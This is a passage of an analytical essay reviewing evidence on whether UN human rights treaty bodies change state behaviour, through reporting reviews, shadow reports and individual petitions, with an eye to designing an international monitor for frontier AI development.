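The second difficulty is that the scores may not be comparable over time. Most of them come from researchers reading the annual reports of the State Department or Amnesty International and placing each country on a scale. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that the people who write these reports now look harder for abuse, look in more places, and count as abuse acts that their predecessors would have passed over. If he is right, a country that treats prisoners as it did in 1985 would get a worse score today, and a country that has improved might appear not to have changed.

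An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 cases of torture in 1990, and monitors discover 20% of them. Country A ratifies a treaty in 2000 and cuts torture to 600 cases by 2010. Country B never ratifies and still has 1,000 cases in 2010. By then, monitors discover 50% of cases in both countries.

| | Actual cases, 1990 | Recorded, 1990 | Actual cases, 2010 | Recorded, 2010 |
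|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (ratified in 2000) | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 300 |
| Country B (never ratified) | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 500 |

Torture in country A fell by 40%, but recorded torture rose by 50%, so a researcher who compares A before and after ratification will wrongly conclude that the treaty made things worse. Comparing A with B in 2010 gives the right answer, 40% less torture, because the stricter monitoring affected both countries equally.

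This is very likely part of what went wrong in the early studies. The number of treaties a country has ratified rarely falls, so it rises over the same decades in which monitors became stricter. In a regression that doesn't account for the year, the effect of stricter monitoring will look like an effect of the treaties. Giving every year its own effect amounts to comparing A with B, and this change made Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's negative result insignificant. They had considered a related worry, that ratifying attracts extra scrutiny. For 15 randomly chosen states, they compared the State Department's reports from three years before ratification of the Convention against Torture, the year itself and three years after, and found no systematic increase in length or detail. This is some evidence against a jump in scrutiny at ratification, but it cannot rule out a slow drift over several decades.

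Nobody knows the real detection rates, so Fariss estimated them. He combined the scores with records of genocides, mass killings and executions. He assumed these records had kept a constant standard, because historians revise them, and let the standard behind the scores shift from year to year. On the corrected scores, respect for these rights had improved over time, and parties to the Convention against Torture did better than non-parties, which reversed the earlier finding.

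The correction is also disputed. In 2018 David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replaced Fariss's data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and the model produced the same upward trend. So the trend came from the decline of mass killing. When they let all the indicators count about equally, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended his result the following year. Monitors probably did become stricter, but how large the correction should be is much less certain, especially for torture. The dispute matters because the best study of reporting uses Fariss's scores.

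### Studies of reporting

A government ratifies a treaty only once, and doing so may take little time. Reporting brings it back before the committee every few years, which is closer to what an AI monitoring body would ask of its members. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons have done most of the statistical work on reporting.

Creamer and Simmons began with women's rights in *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women’s Rights* (2018), using the record of reports to the women's rights committee and the reviews that followed. According to Hicks, the study covered 188 countries and measured outcomes with indices of women's political empowerment and civil rights from Varieties of Democracy, a project that asks country experts for ratings. The model accounted for each country's whole history of reviews rather than one review at a time. Creamer and Simmons found that the accumulation of reporting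 cycles had a statistically significant benefit, which they called "continuous, albeit small".

*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) is the most careful test so far of whether reporting affects torture. Creamer and Simmons followed 154 parties to the Convention against Torture from 1988 to 2014, only 53 of which had completed three or more full cycles of report and review. They measured outcomes with Fariss's corrected score, on which 0 is the average for all countries and years and 1 is one standard deviation better.

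An ordinary regression could not have reliably isolated the effect of reviews. Suppose democracy makes a government more willing to report, and earlier reviews have also helped make the country more democratic. Controlling for democracy would remove part of the effect of those earlier reviews, while leaving it out would attribute democracy's effects to the reviews. Creamer and Simmons therefore used a marginal structural model, which has two steps.

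1. For each country and year they estimated the probability of a review from the country's wealth, population, political institutions, treaty commitments, earlier scores and history of reviews, and from how many of its neighbours report.
2. They weighted each observation by the inverse of the probability of the treatment history it actually had, and then related reviews to the country's score two years later.

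As a simplified illustration, a country that had a 20% chance of a review and underwent one counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times, while a country with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. Unlikely cases get more weight because they are the informative ones. In the weighted data, the measured characteristics should no longer predict which countries had a review, which is roughly what random assignment would have achieved for them. (Creamer and Simmons rescaled the weights to average about 1.)

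A single review had an estimated effect of 0.150, barely distinguishable from zero, and in some other versions of the model the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The effect of the accumulated history of reviews was clearer, and each additional review was associated with a score 0.235 higher. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was purging the leadership of the army and police, and Ukraine's rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution.

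Creamer and Simmons call this improvement modest, but it may seem surprisingly large for a two-day dialogue in Geneva. If every review added 0.235, five would add almost 1.2, nearly twice what Argentina gained from 2004 to 2013. Either the benefit shrinks after the first few reviews, or the number of reviews partly reflects something else, such as a steady civil service that both writes reports on time and runs better prisons.

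The finding about repetition also makes the delays of 2025 and 2026 look worse. At this year's rate, reviews would be 16 years or more apart, so three of them would span more than three decades. If the benefit comes from returning to the same questions while officials and activists still remember the last answers, reviews that far apart may bring very little of it.

Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, documented that reports under several treaties had become more thorough, candid and relevant to what the treaties require, and that more states had learned to collect the necessary information. They also proposed four ways in which reporting could improve conduct: officials come to accept the treaty's norms, ministries learn and build capacity, domestic groups mobilise around the review, and the committees' work influences the development of law. They did not produce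 a new estimate of the effect on conduct and, as they state, did not causally test any of the four. The article makes the earlier results more plausible but does not add to the evidence for them.

### Timing and shared sources

Creamer and Simmons's method removes the bias from characteristics they could measure, but not from a government's intentions, and governments can largely choose when to report. Their earlier article on the Convention against Torture, *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), found that reporting depends heavily on whether neighbouring countries report, on the government's commitment to human rights and on its institutional capacity. New democracies are less likely to report, though their reports tend to be exceptionally good. Creamer and Simmons suspect that new democracies wait until they can cope with the political consequences. A government that has just brought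 its police under control is then likely to report, and its score will keep rising afterwards whatever the committee does.

Their data count against the cruder objection that only well-behaved states report. The parties that never reported started with better average scores than the others, but by 2014 states with even one or two completed reporting cycles had overtaken them. Reporting was also unrelated to a country's earlier record. These findings don't resolve the worry about timing, which is that improving states are the ones that report, because an improving state may well start from a poor record.

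Creamer and Simmons tested how large a hidden difference between reviewed and unreviewed countries would undo their result. With a hidden advantage of 0.1 on the score, the effect of an additional review is no longer significant at the 5% level, though even at 0.16 it is still significant at the 10% level. An advantage of 0.1 is about two-fifths of the estimated effect and well under half of the change in Argentina's score in a single year. A reforming interior minister could plausibly raise a score by that much, so the result is suggestive but not secure.

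The outcome scores and the committees also rely on overlapping sources. Fariss's scores draw on State Department reports, Amnesty reports and Hathaway's torture ratings, and Amnesty also sends shadow reports to the Committee against Torture. A review could therefore affect a country's score even if nothing changed in its prisons.

The direction of this bias is unclear. Reviews bring abuses to light, and if Amnesty's researchers then write them up, the score gets worse. In that case the true benefit is larger than 0.235. But a review also produces new laws, action plans and official promises, and an analyst who reads about them may raise the country's score before police behaviour changes. The study of women's rights is less exposed to this problem because its outcomes come from country experts instead of the State Department, although the experts also know which laws have passed. The two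 studies found the same pattern of small gains that build up with repetition, which is somewhat reassuring because they covered different committees and used quite different kinds of score. However, the same two researchers did both studies, so an independent replication would be more useful than extending the research to another treaty.

### What an average effect leaves open

Even a perfect regression of this kind could miss some of a treaty's effects. If the Convention against Torture has made torture less acceptable everywhere, countries that never joined will have improved too, and comparing members with non-members will not reveal the effect. Hathaway conceded this possibility. A regression can also overstate a treaty's benefit if a gain on one right hides a loss on another in the same country. Hicks cites the legal scholar Eric Posner's suggestion that police who lose a case under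 fairer trial rules may turn to beatings instead.

The studies also cannot separate the effects of the parts of a review, because the estimate of 0.235 covers the whole cycle, from the government's report to the concluding observations. No cross-country regression has shown whether most of the benefit would remain without the shadow reports, which would be useful to know when designing a new monitor.

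Better evidence may come from the UN's cash crisis. The cancelled sessions of 2025 and 2026 postponed dozens of reviews for reasons unrelated to the states concerned. Researchers could compare those states with similar ones whose reviews went ahead. This would be much closer to an experiment than anything available so far, but it might still miss a real benefit because there are few cases and the expected effects are small. The first results could not arrive before 2027 or 2028 if researchers used the same two-year delay as Creamer and Simmons.

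All this evidence concerns averages, which limits its use to an AI monitoring body. Hicks reports the historian Samuel Moyn's view that the two camps largely agree on the facts, since both find some effect, but disagree about how much progress is enough. A small improvement on torture is worth having because fewer people suffer. A limit on frontier AI training has to hold in a handful of countries, and one large secret training run could defeat it even if every other party complied. Creamer and Simmons needed data on 154 states over a quarter of a century to detect a modest average gain. No AI monitor will have that many parties with frontier developers, so its staff will have to find out whether each one is complying.

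## Interviews and country studies: what recommendations and shadow reports changed

Cross-country regressions can suggest that conduct improves after repeated reviews, but they cannot show what officials in Wellington or The Hague do with a committee's recommendations. Some researchers have therefore interviewed those officials and searched ministry papers and parliamentary records for evidence that the recommendations had mattered. The most exact count, which covers three countries, found that governments acted on about one recommendation in sixteen, mostly where people in the country were already campaigning for the change.

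### How many recommendations governments act on

*The domestic effectiveness of international human rights monitoring in established democracies* (Krommendijk, 2015) studied the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland. Krommendijk chose these countries because their competent ministries, free press and active civil society should have given recommendations the best chance of having an effect. Between 2010 and 2013 he interviewed 175 people, including officials, members of parliament, judges and activists, and he searched documents going back to the mid-1990s.

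Krommendijk wanted to know whether a recommendation had led a government to do something it would not otherwise have done. He looked for bills or policy papers that cited the recommendation, measures that followed soon after it, and campaigners who had used it in their lobbying. If the government had announced a measure before the recommendation, he took that as evidence against any effect. His standard for success was fairly generous, since he counted new studies and working groups as well as new laws.

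By this standard, the three governments took 74 measures at least partly because of recommendations from six committees. More than 900 recommendations had no effect.

| Committee | Recommendations | Measures that followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee against Torture | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| Committee on the Rights of the Child | 401 | 33 | 8% |
| Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination | 154 | 10 | 6% |
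| Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women | 224 | 14 | 6% |
| Human Rights Committee | 109 | 4 | 4% |
| Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 185 | 0 | 0% |

The totals are approximate because one paragraph often contains several recommendations. The table also leaves out four Finnish measures that followed recommendations by more than one committee.

Most of the recommendations that failed were too vague to require any specific action. The racial discrimination committee told the Netherlands to "take adequate policy measures" so that ethnic minorities would have proper representation in the labour market. The three governments usually answered such recommendations by listing what they already did. They openly rejected other recommendations. New Zealand went on using tasers and private prisons, and the Netherlands kept its euthanasia law and its legal brothels.

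A success rate of about 6% is low, but it amounts to roughly one and a half measures per country per year, in countries that had fewer serious abuses to correct than most. It doesn't contradict the modest gain on torture that Creamer and Simmons found. It does make it less likely, at least for democracies, that the gain came from governments working through the recommendations one by one.

A much wider study, *The Impact of the United Nations Human Rights Treaties* (Heyns and Viljoen 2001), gives a more favorable picture. It covered 20 countries, four from each of the UN's five regions, over the three decades up to 1999. A follow-up continued to June 2019, with Nepal, Turkey and Poland replacing Iran, the Philippines and Romania. In each country, local researchers read the official documents and interviewed people such as activists, officials who write the periodic reports, and lawyers who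 had used the treaties in court.

The original study concluded that the treaties had "an enormous influence". In *Contours of a conclusion, into the sixth UN treaty system decade*, Viljoen and Murray (2024) consider that the new country reports strengthen this finding.

An enormous influence and a 6% success rate can both be true because the two projects counted different things. *What a Difference do 20 Years Make?* (Viljoen and Murray 2024) defines impact to include the influence of the treaties themselves as well as the committees' recommendations, including influence on court judgments and public debate. A constitution that borrows its bill of rights from the Covenant counts, even if the government ignores every recommendation afterwards. The study also looked for correlation and did not require proof of cause. It counted a measure's coming after a recommendation as one sign of influence,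 which is weak evidence when committees make hundreds of recommendations on nearly every subject.

The original study attributed most of the treaties' influence to how they shape a country's own ideas about rights, and much less to what the committees do. The reporting record fits that view. Among the 17 countries in both studies, the number whose reports were on average more than three years late rose from four to eight by 2019 (though the chapter names only seven). If the treaties kept their influence while governments reported later, much of that influence probably did not depend on the reviews.

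Viljoen and Murray warn against applying their results to all UN members. Their sample includes neither the United States nor China, which makes the results harder to apply to monitoring frontier AI. They feared that including all the regional powers would skew the study.

### Why governments act

Krommendijk tested two explanations for the 74 measures. Governments might act because they respect the committee and care what it thinks of them, or because campaigners and politicians at home use its recommendations to press for something they already want.

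Respect for the committees explained very little about which recommendations governments acted on, mainly because officials had so little of it. A Dutch official called the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights "amateurish" and compared it to a kangaroo court. New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, said the racial discrimination committee was "on the outer edges of the UN system". Officials complained that members knew little about their countries and had not prepared. They thought best of the Human Rights Committee, whose questions they found detailed and focused, but only four measures followed from its recommendations. They were often harshest about the Committee on the Rights of the Child, even though the most measures followed from its recommendations.

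Domestic pressure did much better. In all three countries, children's organisations had formed large coalitions with more money and professional staff than most other human rights groups, and they planned their lobbying around the Committee's reviews. Dutch members of parliament cited the Committee's recommendations in 56 sets of parliamentary minutes, compared with 44 for the other five committees combined.

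The comparison between committees is weaker evidence for domestic pressure than it looks, however. The children's committee accounts for 33 of the measures partly because it made about a third of all the recommendations. Its success rate was 8%, against about 5% for the other five combined, but the Committee against Torture also reached 8% with considerably less lobbying. Individual cases are better evidence, because Krommendijk could trace who had used a recommendation and when.

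Some changes needed no campaign. In 2005 the Netherlands abolished life imprisonment for minors after an official who had read the children's committee's recommendation put the change into a bill. No Dutch court had ever imposed the sentence, so nobody objected. Campaigns on asylum policy, by contrast, repeatedly failed. Activists and left-wing politicians in all three countries often cited the committees, but governments still refused to change their policies. Outside pressure seems to tip decisions that are already close, but it rarely overcomes a government with firm views and public support.

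The torture committee's record in New Zealand is the main exception to the finding about respect. For the 2009 review, the government's delegation included prison officials with operational experience. The discussion became more technical, and several officials came away thinking that the Committee's advice was sensible. One of them kept corresponding with a Committee member and set up human rights training for prison staff. The Committee had also objected that the authority investigating complaints against the police employed current and former police officers, and the authority then replaced much of its staff. A monitor of AI companies could easily do something similar by asking for delegations that include engineers as well as diplomats.

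### Review by experts and review by other governments

The treaty bodies compete with a newer UN process, the Universal Periodic Review, which began after the UN created the Human Rights Council in 2006. Under it, governments review one another every few years on all their human rights obligations. Each recommendation carries the name of the country that made it, and the government under review says publicly which ones it accepts.

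Carraro (2019) compared the two procedures in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, using 40 interviews and an online survey of the diplomats and committee members involved. She asked how far each procedure puts pressure on states, helps them learn, describes their situation accurately and gives them advice they can carry out.

Most respondents thought the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review each other, put considerable pressure on governments, while most thought the treaty bodies created only some public pressure or none. However, a large majority thought the treaty bodies gave an accurate overview of a country, and only half thought the same of the Universal Periodic Review. One interviewee suggested removing the country names from the reports on Finland and China and asking a reader which country respects human rights more. The interviewee thought the reader would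 answer correctly from the treaty bodies' conclusions, but probably not from the governments' recommendations.

The recommendations governments make to each other are often vague, largely because governments are gentle with their peers. Of the 46,584 made by May 2016, only 34% asked for a specific action. The treaty bodies' recommendations are far more detailed, although many diplomats called them unrealistic.

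The pressure a recommendation creates depends on who makes it. A diplomat told Carraro that rejecting an expert's recommendation is easier than rejecting a country's, because with a country "it is Germany, it is the USA". Another said that governments that care about human rights take the treaty bodies more seriously, and that the rest forget about them after leaving the room. Carraro's earlier article, *The United Nations Treaty Bodies and Universal Periodic Review* (2017), found that political influence does only harm in the treaty bodies, by damaging their credibility, but has some benefits in the Universal Periodic Review, where governments review each other.

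This suggests that experts should establish the facts and other governments should apply pressure. But this would still depend on some government being willing to offend the one under review, which is hardest when that is the United States or China.

### What interviews can prove

Carraro defends her reliance on opinions partly by arguing that a procedure without sanctions works only if the people involved believe in it. Krommendijk's results count against this, since the committee that officials often rated lowest produced the most measures. Both may be right about different countries. Diplomats' opinions of a committee hardly matter where there are strong domestic campaigners, but where there are none, the government's own attitude may be the only influence on whether it acts.

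Participants also have a stake in their answers. Among committee members, 77% said the treaty bodies' recommendations were largely or completely feasible, but only 53% of the diplomats who receive those recommendations agreed. The exact percentages match a sample of 43 committee members and 30 diplomats, so the sample was probably small. Carraro did not survey activists or the officials in national capitals who would have to carry out the recommendations.

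Interviews are good at revealing how something happened. Only an interview revealed that one official's initiative had led to the Dutch change on life sentences. Interviews are much worse at establishing what would have happened without the recommendation, because witnesses see the recommendation and the result but seldom all the other causes. In 2006, the Committee against Torture raised the case of a former Chicago police chief accused of systematic torture. One of Carraro's interviewees said the pressure was "so strong that he actually was investigated and then convicted". But special prosecutors in Chicago had been investigating since 2002, so the Committee cannot have started the investigation, though it may have helped to keep the case going.

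Krommendijk reduced this problem by checking what people told him against dates and documents. His count may still include measures the government would have taken a year later anyway, and it will miss slow changes in how officials think, which leave no written record.

### How a shadow report enters a review

If recommendations work mainly through people within the country, it helps that those people can also influence what the committee recommends, usually by submitting shadow reports. The writers range from international organisations such as Amnesty International, which covers every kind of right, to small local groups that focus on one subject. Often dozens of groups combine their material in a joint report. Most shadow reports go through the treaty article by article, and ESCR-Net, a network of groups working on economic and social rights, warns that they can be formulaic. It recommends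 also bringing short factsheets to Geneva, because committee members can absorb them faster.

The treaties do not specify where committees may get their information. Before the committees came to welcome outside material, activists contacted members privately, and members were advised not to mention the activists' documents in public (Takata 2024, *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities*).

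Organisations can now write to a committee at three stages:

1. Before the committee draws up its list of issues, they can suggest questions for the government.
2. Before the public dialogue, they can respond to the government's report and brief members in person.
3. After the review, they can send their own account of what the government has done about the recommendations chosen for follow-up.

The first stage is probably the most valuable, because a problem on the list will almost certainly come up in the dialogue. Under simplified reporting, the list also determines what the government has to write about.

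Besides having no investigators, the committees have far too much to read. According to figures Krommendijk cites, 92 governments submitted 139 reports totaling 11,294 pages in 2010. If an 80-page report omits the country's worst prison, somebody who has visited the prison will notice at once, but a part-time expert from another continent can read the report carefully and miss the omission.

It is harder to tell how much of what activists write ends up in the recommendations. ISHR's *Engaging prior to the Treaty Body review* gives a clear example from South Africa's first review by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 2018. Three organisations submitted a joint report on people who defend economic and social rights, including in mining areas. The Committee then gave the subject its own paragraph, with three recommendations. But the guide encourages activists to take part,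 and such guides are more likely to describe successes than reports that committees ignored.

McMahon (2013), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, found a high correlation between the recommendations that civil society organisations suggested for the review and those that governments went on to make. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that governments took their ideas from the organisations, since both will mention a country's prisons if they are notorious. The organisations also repeat earlier UN recommendations, so some of the influence may run the other way. A stronger test would count how many facts found only in a shadow report reached the final text.

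### How New Zealand ended the defence for hitting children

The best-documented change in Krommendijk's study concerns section 59 of New Zealand's Crimes Act, which gave parents charged with assaulting a child a defence if they had used reasonable force to correct the child's behaviour. Children's organisations, including Save the Children and End Physical Punishment of Children, were lobbying for its repeal before the Committee on the Rights of the Child first recommended a ban in 1997.

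The government did not act, and the Committee repeated its recommendation in October 2003. Three days later Sue Bradford, a Green member of parliament, announced a bill to repeal the section. She said the Committee's two recommendations had "stirred" her into political action. Children's organisations advised her while the bill was before parliament and used the recommendations in meetings with ministers. Christian groups and much of the public opposed the bill, fearing it would undermine parents' authority. Parliament passed it in 2007.

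The evidence that the recommendation influenced the law is unusually strong, because the bill's sponsor named it as a motive. The evidence that activists influenced the recommendation is weaker. Krommendijk shows that activists were campaigning, but does not trace the Committee's wording to a particular shadow report. The Committee may not have needed one, since any lawyer could look up section 59.

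The repeal also had other possible causes. The campaign was older than the first recommendation, and the country's Children's Commissioner supported repeal. Bradford had probably been considering a bill already, since she can hardly have gone from first idea to public announcement in three days. A detailed 2008 history of the campaign attributes the result to a "rich combination of influences". Krommendijk concludes that the recommendations helped to tip a close and bitter debate by giving one side international backing. Parliament might well have repealed the section without the Committee, though probably later.

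The Committee recommended in 1996 that Finland create a Children's Ombudsman, but Finns had been discussing the idea since the 1980s. In 2000 the government still thought it unlikely that the country would create the post. A new government put it in its programme in 2003, and the first ombudsman took office in 2005. The change of government explains this at least as well as the recommendation does, although Finnish campaigners had used the Committee's text to keep the proposal under discussion.

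Activists could argue about section 59 or a missing ombudsman without secret information. The South African report on threatened activists is closer to the kind of evidence a committee cannot find for itself.

### Who cannot reach the committee

Shadow reports tend to come from countries where writing one is safe. ISHR and other organisations warn in *At a crossroads* (2026) that fear of reprisals remains acute for activists in many countries. The Secretary-General publishes a yearly report on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN, but any count of such cases will understate the problem because it omits people who decide that contacting the UN is too dangerous. A very repressive government might therefore appear in few cases or none.

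China has used several methods against its critics. In September 2013 the authorities stopped the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she left for a human rights course in Geneva, a few weeks before other governments were due to review China. She had campaigned for citizens to have a say in the government's report. She became seriously ill in detention and died in March 2014. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Chinese officials had photographed and filmed activists on UN premises, and that China had used its seat on the UN committee that accredits non-governmental organisations to block critical groups.

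The last method works less well against the treaty bodies because, as Takata notes, they do not rely on UN accreditation. Intimidation hasn't silenced them either. ISHR's *Repository of United Nations recommendations on human rights in China* (2024) collects the recommendations that UN human rights bodies, including the treaty bodies, have made to China since 2018. But committees that have to rely on exiles and foreign organisations will know less about current conditions in a particular town or prison.

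Open access also lets in organisations that governments run or control, which diplomats call GONGOs (governmental non-governmental organisations). The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported in 2025 that more than half of the roughly 100 Chinese organisations with UN accreditation had close ties to the government or the Communist Party. Such groups can send a committee many reports praising the government and take up time in its briefings. Committee members can compare these groups' claims with those of independent groups if the country has an active civil society, but this is much harder when every surviving organisation needs the government's approval.

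Money also skews what committees hear about free countries. Krommendijk found the strongest coalitions around children's rights, which are relatively uncontroversial and attract professional organisations. Groups that work for unpopular people, such as rejected asylum seekers, or in poorer countries far from Geneva, are less likely to be able to send anyone. A committee may therefore hear almost nothing about a problem that is worse than the ones it hears about in detail.

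The UN's cash crisis has made it harder for activists to reach the committees. Since January 2024 they have been unable to brief the committees online during sessions, although the UN kept the hybrid format for dialogues with governments. The UN also confirms session dates so late that people who need visas may not have time to get them. *At a crossroads* gives attendance figures for two committees.

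| Committee | Before | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee against Torture (organisations in private briefings) | 111 (2023) | 65 | −41% |
| Human Rights Committee (civil society participants) | 220 (2024) | 94 | −57% |

Cancelled sessions explain part of the fall. The Human Rights Committee normally meets three times a year and lost one session in 2025, so about 147 people would have come if interest had not changed. The actual figure was more than a third lower. The rest of the decline probably comes from travel costs, late dates and the lack of an online alternative, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

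Deaf people nearly lost all access to the disability committee's session in March 2026. Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* reports that the UN's Geneva office tried to withdraw funding for sign interpretation and captioning. The funding was secured 20 days before the session, after public complaints and letters to senior UN officials.

### Are shadow reports too partisan to trust?

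Governments often object that committees believe whatever activists tell them. In an internal briefing that Krommendijk quotes, New Zealand's Ministry of Women's Affairs complained that the women's rights committee gave "undue weight" to non-governmental organisations "without any supporting evidence". Dutch officials made similar complaints. These complaints are partly justified, because activists choose their facts to support a cause, some depend on donors who expect dramatic findings, and the committees have no staff who could go and check the claims.

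The usual reply is that a government's report is partisan too, and that a committee does better with two partial accounts than with one. The government sees the criticism and can answer it in the public dialogue, while activists who exaggerate risk losing the trust of committee members they will need again at the next review. Officials also have a motive for attacking the source of criticism. Krommendijk concluded that they both rejected recommendations because they distrusted the committees and disparaged the committees because they disliked the recommendations.

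Some evidence also suggests that committees do more than repeat what activists tell them. Kahn-Nisser, who studied the Committee against Torture's criticism of states, argues that different factors drive criticism by intergovernmental bodies and criticism by non-governmental organisations, partly because intergovernmental bodies have to consider the interests of the states that fund them. If so, a committee is more likely to soften an activist's complaint than to exaggerate it.

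A government's dialogue with a committee is an imperfect way to correct errors. Several officials told Krommendijk that they suspected committees of finishing some of their conclusions before the government had spoken. If they were right, the government's chance to correct an error came too late. Even a fair dialogue often ends with conflicting accounts, such as an activist saying that guards beat prisoners and a minister denying it, and the committee has to decide whom to believe.

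National human rights institutions, such as ombudsmen and human rights commissions, could reduce the problem. States set them up by law to protect rights. The best are independent of the government, and some have legal powers to investigate that activists lack. The committees on racial discrimination and on women's rights let institutions with the top international accreditation speak during the dialogue with the government. Takata reports that researchers disagree about how much these institutions add, and some consider activists more independent. The institutions are also least likely to be independent under the governments that most need monitoring.

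## Compliance data: what individual petitions achieved

An individual petition gets a more definite answer than a shadow report. The committee has to decide whether the state broke the treaty and, if so, what the state should do for the petitioner. Researchers can then check whether the state did it. In the largest count so far, states complied with 19% to 39% of the decisions against them, depending on how compliance is defined.

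### The procedure step by step

The Human Rights Committee receives more petitions than any other treaty body. The other committees follow much the same procedure.

1. The state accepts the procedure, in this case by joining an optional protocol to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026) gives the number of acceptances as 116, out of 175 parties to the Covenant. Neither the United States nor China has accepted.
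2. The victim writes to the UN human rights office in Geneva. Somebody else may write if the victim is dead, missing or in detention. UN staff screen the complaint and decide whether to register it.
3. If the person faces harm that nobody could undo, such as deportation to a country where they risk torture, the Committee can ask the state to wait. The UN calls such a request an interim measure.
4. The government has six months to answer in writing, and the petitioner comments on the answer. If the government does not reply, the Committee relies on the petitioner's account as far as the evidence supports it.
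5. The Committee decides whether the petition is admissible. The petitioner must have exhausted domestic remedies, which means going through any national courts that offered a realistic chance. The claim also needs enough supporting evidence and must concern events after the state accepted the procedure.
6. If the petition is admissible, the Committee decides at the same meeting whether the state violated the Covenant. Where it did, the Views recommend remedies, such as releasing the petitioner, paying compensation or changing a law.
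7. The state has 180 days to report what it has done. The petitioner comments again, and the Committee grades the response from A to E, as it does after a country review.

### Backlog and delay

The United Nations' *HRTB Weekly Update* (2026) reports that 1,604 registered petitions were waiting for a committee decision at the end of 2025. Of these, 845 had complete files and needed only the decision. Another 616 complaints were still waiting for staff to analyse or register them. The UN registered 306 petitions during the year, and a committee asked the state for interim measures in 166 of them.

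*Giving Due Consideration*, a study of how national courts treat the committees' findings, reports that the committees together adopted about 250 decisions a year in 2018 and 2019, before the cash crisis. At that pace, deciding the registered petitions alone would take more than six years. The procedure is also tiny compared with that of a regional court. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) had 59,800 applications pending at the end of October.

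The Human Rights Committee decided 446 cases in 2024, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Second Session* (2024). This is very probably a record, because the Committee had averaged around 100 a year. But 252 of the petitions came from Italian prisoners serving life without parole for mafia offences, and the Committee dealt with all of them in one joint decision. The official count treats all 252 as violations. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights, a Geneva organisation that follows the Committee, went through the decision and reported in *The United Nations Human Rights Committee's Jurisprudence* (2025) that the Committee had found violations in only 26 of the petitions. It had declared 208 inadmissible and discontinued 18.

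Excluding the Italian case, the Committee dealt with about 194 petitions in 2024. In 2025 it dealt with 117, 66 of them in March (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Committee Adopts Annual Report 2024-2025*, 2025) and 51 in July (UN Geneva, 2025), and then lost its autumn session. According to ISHR's *UN80*, lost meeting time postponed decisions on 185 petitions across all the committees that year.

Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, puts the average time from submission to published Views at four years, with wide variation. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 4184th meeting* (2025) mentions 44 petitions, filed between 2016 and 2023, that a working group had prepared that February. The oldest had been waiting for at least eight years.

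Petitions that are decided on the merits nearly always succeed. At its sessions in March 2025, July 2025 and March 2026, the Human Rights Committee found a violation in 96 of the 98 cases it decided on the merits. Much of this is probably selection, since the Committee rejects badly supported claims as inadmissible, though governments may see it as bias. Findings of no violation were more common in 2021, when they made up 15% of all outcomes.

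Petition counts are a poor guide to where abuse is worst. After Italy, the countries with the most decided petitions in 2024 were Belarus, with 83, and Sweden, with 30, while hardly any came from Africa or South Asia. The counts depend on whether the state has accepted the procedure and whether local lawyers know about it. Complaints from insiders at AI companies would probably be just as uneven.

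### How often states comply

The political scientists Andreas Ullmann and Andreas von Staden collected more than 1,400 decisions from 1979 to 2019 in which one of eight committees found a violation. They scored compliance with each decision using what the government and the petitioner wrote to the committee during follow-up. Ullmann summarises the results in *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, published by OpenGlobalRights.

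A state's report on its own compliance can be hard to grade. In 2015 the Human Rights Committee held Colombia responsible for failing to investigate the disappearance of two men at the hands of paramilitaries. Colombia later reported 35 investigative steps and said the case was still open. The families' lawyer answered that the investigation was still at a preliminary stage more than 20 years after the disappearance. In 2024 the Committee graded Colombia's response to five of its six recommendations C (unsatisfactory) and its response to the sixth B (partly satisfactory).

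Colombia scores zero for this case under an all-or-nothing rule and slightly more under a rule that gives credit for partial measures. Such differences explain much of the gap between 19% and 39%. In an invented example, states carry out two out of ten decisions fully, four halfway and four not at all. The all-or-nothing rate is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%, while the rate with partial credit is (2 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 40%.

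Compliance rates also depend on how researchers treat missing information. In *Institutional Overlap and Comparative Effectiveness*, a study of torture-related cases in Europe, von Staden found that 30 of 167 committee decisions never appeared in a follow-up report. He included them in the total but did not count them as compliance, which gave a compliance rate of 45.5%. Excluding them would have raised the rate to 55.5%.

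Ullmann sees no sign that compliance has been declining. The rate fell in the early 2000s, when the committees began issuing more decisions, recovered in the early 2010s and then levelled off at around 40%, presumably on the more generous measure. But the data end in 2019, before the worst of the cash crisis.

### Comparing the committees with regional courts

For comparison, Ullmann cites other researchers' estimates of 50–60% compliance with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 14% with those of the Inter-American Court. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the three systems. Taken literally, they would put the committees well ahead of the Inter-American Court, whose judgments are legally binding.

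The Inter-American Court typically orders a long list of remedies, often including prosecutions and new legislation, and a state has fully complied only when it has carried out all of them. Many European judgments require little more than a payment. A committee of government representatives supervises the European cases and closes each one when it is satisfied, whereas the UN committees assess compliance with their own decisions. The systems also cover different countries.

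Von Staden removed some of these differences by comparing only decisions against 21 European states on the same right, freedom from torture and ill-treatment. He separated cases about planned expulsions, usually of rejected asylum seekers who feared torture at home, from cases about past or ongoing violations.

| Kind of case | European Court: complied | Two UN committees: complied |
|---|---|---|
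| Planned expulsion | 10 of 14 (71%) | 64 of 88 (73%) |
| Past or continuing violation | 544 of 1,493 (36%) | 12 of 79 (15%) |
| Friendly settlement | 14 of 14 (100%) | none |
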